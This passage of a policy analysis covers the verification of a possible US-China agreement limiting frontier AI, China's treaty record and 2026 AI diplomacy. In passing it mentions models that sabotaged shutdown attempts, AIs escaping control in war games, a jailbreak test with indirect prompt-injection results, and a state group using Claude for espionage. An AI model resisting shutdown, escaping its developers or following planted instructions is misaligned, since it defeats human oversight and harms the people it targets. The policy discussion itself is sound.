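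Any of these systems will also raise false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one country treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation, and cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons as an example of the danger. It recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would eventually establish whether the cause was an error or a deliberate breach.

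Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can never remove the need for trust. Each government would still have to rely on the other's initial count of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He is right, but an agreement needs only a good enough chance of detecting cheating. Several independent checks could provide that even if each has flaws, as long as no single trick can defeat them all.

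### Could inspectors simply move into the companies?

AI Frontiers argued in August 2026 that governments could do without most of this equipment. Its proposal, whole-lab inspection, would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question employees, examine the hardware, and use AI systems to search the records for possible violations.

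AI companies already keep much of this information. Most record their employees' screens and keystrokes, according to AI Frontiers, and they log experiments to keep track of compute. Inspectors could use these records to enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, or limits on post-training, the later training that improves a model's skills and behaviour. For example, they could find the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were forbidden research.

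The proposal makes a good case that known companies can be monitored with existing methods. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Finding unknown projects is a separate problem, for which AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data, with the gaps described above.

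Whole-lab inspection also works without new technology, partly because it doesn't try to keep companies' secrets from the inspectors. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets are easy to steal anyway, since employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack suppliers. Kokotajlo similarly assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies. But an inspector could read everything, while a spy gets only some of the secrets and may not know whether they are current. The argument also applies mostly to trade secrets. If a company worked for its country's military, foreign inspectors might learn things that its government would never agree to reveal.

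The lead-first camp also objects that Chinese inspectors would see the methods that help keep American companies ahead. Someone could believe that inspections would catch nearly every violation and still oppose them for this reason.

Kokotajlo worries that if auditors visit once a month, a company has a month to misbehave. He also worries that if there are only a few auditors, experts may persuade them that a dangerous experiment is harmless safety research. Permanent inspectors would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. He therefore favors publishing logs of the research as it happens, so that rival companies and outside scientists can examine them too. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

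Estimates of when verification could be ready vary widely, partly because they assume different amounts of effort and secrecy. The longest timeline comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

| Source | When checks could be ready | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Now | Inspectors see nearly everything inside the companies |
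| 80,000 Hours, quoting Kokotajlo | 6 to 18 months | A crash programme, with existing data centres switched off if equipment for limiting them isn't ready |
| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | 1 to 2 years | Monitoring devices in licensed data centres |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | A few years | A serious effort to build and install special hardware |

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These are his group's projections, and nobody has yet built such a system at full scale.

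The existing equipment is small in scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot recomputation system on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware company with a commercial interest in the field, but it acknowledges that many components are still in development. One is a way to prove that a rack's memory has been wiped, which would stop a company from slowly building up the results of a forbidden training run. An early test took about 24 hours for one rack and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

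Friedman reports that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, leak protection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry set up a consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre and places to test the hardware. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools. A lack of money explains much of the delay, so the Oxford report's "few years" may not begin until governments fund the work.

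Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage, because the incident channel described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) is not an inspection agreement. Researchers from both countries have at least begun to study the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification.

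### What are researchers working on?

People could discover better algorithms even if every chip were accounted for, so MIRI's draft bans some kinds of research. In June 2026 Scher, the draft's lead author, asked how governments could verify such a ban. He catalogued 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranked those within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
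|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of their code | Controlled workplaces without personal devices |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Allowing chips to run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge and AI systems | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping today's algorithms and data secret |

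Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last group, would make violations less likely without detecting any. Scher gives no probability of detection for the other 23, so his ranking shows which mechanisms to develop first but not whether all of them together would be enough.

The main difficulty is that some research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers came up with around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. That is less than half the threshold above which MIRI's draft would require owners to declare a cluster. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

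Other evidence is more encouraging. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of several of the most important improvements vary with scale. One participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. That is compatible with Scher's figure if the many innovations that came from small experiments account for little of the total progress. A covert team might find promising ideas using a few chips but would need many more chips to learn which ideas worked at large scale.

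This is why Scher particularly values checks on the methods used in declared training runs. A team that had made a discovery in secret would be tempted to use it in a large, monitored data centre. Software could compare the training code with methods known before the agreement and flag anything new. The check would not reveal the secret research or stop the team from using the discovery on hidden chips.

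People are the other source of evidence. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them. He suggests offering whistleblowers anonymity, rewards, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could also look for suspicious hiring, chip rentals, and communications.

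He is cautious about some of the alternatives. Lie detectors are not reliable for screening, though a weak signal might prompt further investigation. Signed statements of compliance would be easy to obtain but of little use against a competent government. Many of the stronger measures, such as monitoring researchers' devices, could also be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

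A legal ban would discourage most people even if inspectors missed some violations. Scher speculatively estimates that frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. But this estimate mainly concerns companies and individuals who fear punishment. A researcher in a secret government project would have official protection and might go to prison for exposing the project.

Automating AI research would further weaken the evidence that people can provide. A covert project now needs both experts and compute, and any of the experts might talk. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the work, such a project needs only compute. Governments would face fewer legal and ethical objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, but they could monitor only the systems running on chips they had found. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem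 and remains uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions.

### How far could a covert project get?

The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of success in its scenario, as quoted by a reader on its blog. To succeed, the covert project would have to both stay hidden and advance quickly enough. Some covert projects could stay hidden but fail because they were too slow, so the figure doesn't imply that inspectors would catch more than 90% of them.

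In the discussion of thezvi's post, someone speaking for the Plan A team said that even with skilful preparation, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the expert-level AI systems that the deal allowed for its research without being noticed. The team's best guess was that the project had around a 10% chance of matching the top human experts, undetected, before 2040. They thought the deal itself was much more likely to fail, with about a 50% chance that it would dissolve or badly weaken by then.

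Better algorithms could undermine these estimates. If the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a thirtyfold disadvantage disappears in about three years. The covert project could then train models as good as the best that existed before the deal, although it would still have to go well beyond them. Alexander says the AI Futures Project calculated that hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. That estimate depends on algorithms improving much more slowly than they do now.

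Plan A tries to bring this about by improving its legal AI systems mainly with more chips, which a covert project cannot copy. But any better algorithm that the monitored companies published would also help a covert project. Alexander, like Scher and colleagues, accepts that monitoring would eventually fail if ordinary computers could train a dangerous AI.

Kokotajlo argues that people who fear covert projects should also be more worried about a race. If a hidden cluster with 1% of the world's compute could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months with what they have now. If progress depends heavily on compute, the race is slower and the covert project is much less dangerous. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks an agreement is too risky but an open race is manageable. However, it doesn't show that a government would be deterred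 from cheating, especially if it thought it could control the result.

The reader who quoted the figure also argued that China might gain from signing and cheating even if its covert project never succeeded, because the agreement would slow the United States down. The reader overlooked that the agreement would slow China's own companies down too, but made a fair point that a low chance of success does not necessarily make cheating pointless. A government might run a small covert project as insurance in case the agreement failed.

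Something similar has happened in the AI Futures Project's war games. In perhaps four of about 100 games, players representing the United States and China shut down almost all data centres after an AI escaped, but one or both sides secretly kept a small project running. The games ended before anyone could see which side prevailed. They suggest that people can cheat on an agreement while taking it seriously, though they are not evidence of what real governments would do.

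### What do nuclear and biological weapons inspections suggest?

AI Frontiers compares its plan to nuclear arms inspections. For more than two decades, Americans and Russians entered each other's military bases and counted nuclear warheads, which shows that bitter rivals can accept inspectors. But counting warheads at declared bases is simpler than deciding whether an experiment recorded in a computer log breaks a rule.

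Nuclear inspection has also failed at undeclared sites, where AI inspection would be weakest. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, governments negotiated stronger rules that gave the agency more information and wider access in the countries that accepted them. Handling uranium also leaves physical traces that inspectors can find with a swab, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack.

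Biological weapons are a closer parallel for AI research. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical research. The same laboratories and skills could serve civilian or military purposes, as they can in AI.

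One warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. The convention allowed them to complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. Reliable evidence of the programme's scale came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

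An AI agreement like MIRI's draft would provide far more evidence, including chip records and permanent monitoring of data centres. But, as with the convention, either country could block a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, though Scher notes that no government has ever requested one.

The Soviet case supports ranking whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects, as Scher does. It also shows that a government may wait many years for one to come forward. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet 14 years passed between the convention taking effect and Pasechnik's defection. A covert AI project could employ far fewer people, and fewer still once AI systems were doing the research.

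## Does China want limits on AI, and would it keep to them?

People who reject an AI agreement often expect China to cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. That expectation combines three separate claims: that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, that it would refuse limits, and that it would break any limits it accepted. A government racing to superintelligence might sign a deal that stopped its rival, and one with no interest in superintelligence might cheat to protect a military project.

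### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

China's published plans are mainly about putting AI to use. The AI+ initiative, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025, calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, but sets no target for superintelligence.

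Other official statements are more ambitious. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously and guard against its risks. Translators usually render the phrase as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include today's chatbots. President Xi Jinping said in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he urged self-reliance in chips and software.

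Some heads of Chinese laboratories openly aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also wants to build AGI, and said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%.

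Figures on investment and computing power support his caution. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each invested more than that in 2025 alone, although not all of it went to AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

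Beijing's attitude to foreign chips also suggests that it does not expect decisive superintelligence soon. A government that thought superintelligence was two or three years away, and would be decisive, would have a strong reason to buy every advanced chip it could. But AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. That looks more like a long campaign for technological independence. The evidence is indirect, though, since Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad and Beijing may just fear that Washington will cut off supplies.

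A secret state project would not appear in any of these plans. Still, the public evidence is more consistent with a government that wants leadership and independence in AI than with one staking everything on superintelligence. The government's approach could change quickly, because some companies already want to build superintelligence and the state could decide to back them much more heavily.

### Would Beijing sign limits?

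China has made many proposals for governing AI but has proposed few limits on it. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The following month, at Bletchley Park in Britain, China joined the United States and others in a declaration that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it.

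Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, and its foreign ministry repeated that position in September, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Both ideas would give China and developing countries more say over rules that American companies and their government might otherwise set, but neither would limit what a Chinese company may train.

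China has resisted numerical limits on weapons in which it trails. It has consistently rejected talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China might accept an equal ceiling on AI training more readily than an equal percentage cut in warheads, but the ceiling would still leave American companies with the better existing models. Neither China nor the United States signed a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 countries endorsed at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

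Chinese scholars were deeply suspicious of Anthropic's June call for a conditional pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company made the call three days after confidentially filing to go public, and released two new models five days after the call. Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. The Fudan scholars suggest that the warnings about danger also advertised Anthropic's technical lead to investors.

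Some of their practical objections also come up in the American debate, such as the difficulty of checking whether a company has really slowed down. They add that small companies and open-source developers would be hard to cover. AI models also change within months or weeks, they argue, so several generations might pass before negotiators finished an agreement. The scholars conclude that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities".

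They worry particularly about verifying American compliance. In May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, where outsiders would have great difficulty seeing what was happening. The Financial Times had also reported that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use a model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably ask whether a pause would apply to the American government's own projects.

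A companion analysis, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), criticises Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. It interprets his choice to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use as an attempt to please the Trump administration. It also argues that mandatory testing would be a small burden for Anthropic, which already does much of it, but a larger one for start-ups, universities and open-source developers.

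The Fudan scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, and their scepticism about a plan led by a company does not rule out a treaty between states. They complain that corporate promises mean little "without state-level enforcement", which a treaty could supply, but they do not call for a treaty. Because the US government does not support a binding limit on frontier AI, China has not had to say whether it would accept one.

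### What happened to China's earlier promises?

Several of China's commitments offer some evidence about how it might treat an AI agreement. Outsiders could check much more about some of these commitments than about others.

| Commitment | What China promised | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined 1992 | Not to help other countries get nuclear weapons | Inspections in the countries that receive exports, and foreign intelligence |
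| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, signed 1996 | Not to carry out nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors, but no on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified 1997 | To have no chemical weapons and to declare past programmes | Declarations, routine inspections and a right to demand challenge inspections |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), joined 2001 | To cut tariffs and open protected markets | Complaints by trading partners and rulings by panels |
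| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Not to steal trade secrets online to help its companies | Each country's own detection |
| "Phase One" trade deal, 2020 | To buy $200 billion more from the United States over two years than at 2017 levels | Published trade statistics |

China's record on nuclear non-proliferation was poor at first but later improved. Before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory that inspectors could not visit. After American intelligence discovered the sale, Beijing said it had not known about it, and in 1996 it promised not to assist any nuclear facility outside international inspection.

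The following year China promised Washington that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it cancelled the sale of a uranium conversion plant. China had an incentive to do so, because the promise helped open the way for American nuclear exports to China. Even so, Iran later built such a plant with the help of Chinese designs it already had. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because a country that stops supplying chips cannot take back the knowledge it has already shared.

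Inspectors have checked China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention more thoroughly than its compliance with any other security commitment. China declared former production facilities, and international inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed or converted them. They have since visited hundreds of Chinese industrial sites. The United States says it cannot certify that China is complying, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. But the United States has never used its right to demand a challenge inspection, so its doubts remain unresolved.

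China announced its last nuclear test in July 1996. In February 2026 an American official accused it of secretly carrying out at least one more, in June 2020, and muffling the explosion to hide it. China denied this. The test-ban organisation's sensors recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for experts to identify the cause. Inspecting the site might settle the matter, but the test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it takes effect, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

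The 2015 pledge is the case most like an unverified AI agreement. Washington had been preparing sanctions when Xi and President Barack Obama each promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018 American officials said that China had broken the pledge, and prosecutors charged two men linked to Chinese intelligence with a hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies.

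China may have complied only while it feared sanctions. Or it may have reorganised its hackers and they became harder to see, in which case some of the improvement was never real. The difference matters for AI because a credible penalty might have kept China complying in the first case, while the second calls for better detection.

In trade, China kept the commitments that were easiest to measure at the border. Its average tariff fell from about 15% to under 10% within a decade of joining the WTO. It was slower to open markets that the state wanted to protect. It promised to open card payments to foreign companies by the end of 2006 and lost a WTO case over them in 2012, but did not let an American card company process local payments until 2020. It complied more quickly after losing a case over rare earths (metals used in electronics), dropping its export quotas within months. It has since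 restricted rare earths again, through licences that it justifies on security grounds.

Anyone could see from the trade figures that China was falling short of the Phase One deal. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought less than 60% of the American exports it had promised to buy, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. Detecting it accomplished little because the United States left existing tariffs in place but imposed no new penalty specifically for the missed purchases.

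China has also rejected a ruling under a treaty it had ratified. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. Beijing called the ruling void and kept its bases there. The Council in MIRI's draft would face a similar difficulty if it had to tell a great power to give up something the power considered vital.

China's compliance has varied across these cases. It has complied most reliably when a promise was specific, outsiders could see a breach, and China stood to lose something it wanted by breaking the promise. Breaches would be easier to detect under Plan A and MIRI's draft than under most of these agreements. But none of the earlier promises required China to give up a technology that might decide the balance of power, so it could be much more tempted to cheat on AI.

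### Does Beijing want AI arms control because it means to cheat?

The strongest version of the accusation comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a national security think tank in Virginia. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else, and because "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

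An American company could sue its government, an employee could go to the press, and Congress could investigate. China has much weaker versions of these checks, so a secret breach would be easier to organise there. This is a good reason to insist on inspectors and to distrust a bare promise, but it doesn't establish what Beijing intends.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China's intentions is thin. Their historical cases are Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. For China they cite its conduct in trade, and the record supports part of that complaint. They do not discuss how China has behaved under the chemical weapons, nuclear or test-ban treaties. China's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan would have helped their case, while its cancellation of a planned nuclear plant in Iran would have complicated it.

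Those who cite the Treaty of Versailles acknowledge that the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. The case therefore also supports a different conclusion from theirs, that better inspectors would not have helped much but an agreed penalty might have, as it might have with the Phase One trade deal.

China's refusal to join nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow is another test of the theory. If Beijing thought it could sign any arms control agreement and quietly ignore it, it should have been eager for those talks. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that nuclear treaties involve inspections, and that China wants only the kind of AI agreement that nobody can check. That is plausible, and Washington could test it fairly easily by proposing inspections in an AI agreement and seeing whether Beijing accepts them.

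They rule this out because they think AI is impossible to verify. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude "largely" wrote the section containing much of this argument, based on a conversation with one of them. According to that section, neither computing hours nor model weights are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". It does not address network taps, recomputation or resident inspectors, but verification is impossible only if these would fail too.

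Dodge and Hochberg do have recent evidence that China exploits American AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign by itself. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology and chemical companies, and succeeded with roughly four. The 2015 pledge covers only espionage meant to give Chinese companies an advantage, but the campaign shows that Beijing exercises little restraint where it has made no promise.

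Their recommendation goes further than the lead-first camp's. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent and to move "as quickly as possible", with no plan to use any of the lead for safety work. Yet they also describe models that sabotaged attempts to shut them down. If those warnings are right, moving quickly carries a risk that their policy doesn't address.

### Would Washington keep its word?

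A Chinese negotiator could find equally good reasons to doubt that the United States would keep to an agreement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Russia gave it a reason to leave the INF Treaty by deploying a missile that broke the treaty's limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

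The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is probably the most damaging example. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. China was a party to the deal, so it saw that Iran's verified compliance did not stop the United States from leaving. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the limits expired too soon and left out Iran's missiles, but those terms had been in the agreement from the start.

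When the United States has withdrawn from agreements, it has mostly done so openly and legally. Notice gives the other country time to prepare, which it would not have if it were being deceived. But notice is less reassuring when the country leaving has several times as much compute. If the United States left an AI agreement after five years, China could know the exact date in advance and still be unable to catch up.

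The United States is also wary of inspectors. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they might expose commercial and defence secrets. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. The United States did destroy its declared chemical stockpile under international supervision, finishing in 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline.

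A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that American tariffs on China broke trade rules. The United States appealed to a body that could no longer hear cases, because the United States had been blocking the appointment of its judges. The United States also rejected a ruling on a security matter, refusing to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful.

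An AI treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could drop it. Federal law doesn't require American companies to stop training dangerous models. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

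Beijing could also doubt American promises to share the benefits of AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, and the company had to switch the models off for everyone. Fudan University presents this as a warning to American companies about relying on the state, but it also gives foreign governments reason to be wary of relying on American companies. China would therefore want any access it received under an agreement to be hard to revoke.

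### How do Chinese laboratories handle safety?

Even if Beijing signed in good faith, Chinese companies would have to carry out the agreement, and their public record on safety is weak. By one count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories have published safety evaluations of their models. So outsiders often cannot tell whether the others test for dangerous abilities privately or not at all.

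The best-known outside test comes from the US government's CAISI, which in September 2025 tried a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards) on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working with.

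CAISI has an interest in showing that American models are better, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. DeepSeek reported more favorable results from its own tests. In a *Nature* paper the same month, it rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate and about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but acknowledged that jailbreaks made R1 much less safe. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can refuse a plain request but comply with a disguised one. Both are more than a year old, and American and Chinese models have changed greatly since.

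Nationality only partly explains how companies differ on safety. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, did about as badly as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and all five were far behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Chinese companies already obey demanding rules on other subjects. Before they offer a chatbot to the public, they have to satisfy regulators that it is safe. The technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with threats to the political system, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought not to answer. Yet a leading company's model helps with 94% of malicious requests once someone uses a simple trick to get around its safeguards. The state evidently can make laboratories test their models, but so far it has used that power mostly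 to control what the models say.

There are signs of wider concern in China. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and a government-backed framework published in September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing large models. Shared methods would help an agreement, because inspectors need to agree on what counts as a dangerous result, but nobody is required to use them.

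### What have the two governments agreed?

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not become a regular series. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The best-documented result of the May summit was a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, while the commitments on AI came in September.

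Just before the Washington summit, officials discussed AI during trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The presidents then agreed to set up a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, create a channel for communicating about incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

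The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading because it also covers ordinary AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has decided that the US government should say "super intelligence" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the agreement, and the Chinese one calls it an AI dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while China's State Council said "in November".

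Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow down AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The incident channel was little more than an idea at that stage. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, addressed the same problem in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side who said that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to turn to specific issues in November.

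The commentary proposed that the countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that fails to report one. Such a penalty would turn a hotline into an obligation to report. The commentary is not an official position, but an outlet so close to the state would be unlikely to publish an idea that Beijing found unacceptable.

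American officials described similar subjects. According to Anadolu Agency, Bessent said later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

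Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in overseas data centres. Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that the two had not defined the "minimum guardrails" they favoured, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

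The most specific result, according to Bessent, was that the presidents agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is known mainly from his account, and Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention it. The understanding also leaves open which operations count as "major" and how much a human has to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by AI is involved in the decision but may not be in control of it. Each country would also struggle to check from outside how the other's military software works.

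It is unclear whether the new dialogue has held its November round. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. In it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If officials did meet, they might have begun to define incidents or compare tests. The only confirmed exchange was in September, and its known results are the dialogue itself and the incident channel.

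The talks have not required either government to slow a training run, admit an inspector or accept a penalty, so they are weak evidence that either would sign a binding limit. They are somewhat better evidence that Beijing is willing to discuss loss of control, since Xi raised human control himself and commentators close to the state want rules for reporting models that escape. Washington's willingness to sign is at least as doubtful as Beijing's, because the US president has publicly opposed the kind of regulation that a binding agreement would require. The incident channel could soon be a harder test, if a Chinese or American model escapes its developer's control and its government has to decide whether to tell the other.

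## Is there enough time for either strategy?

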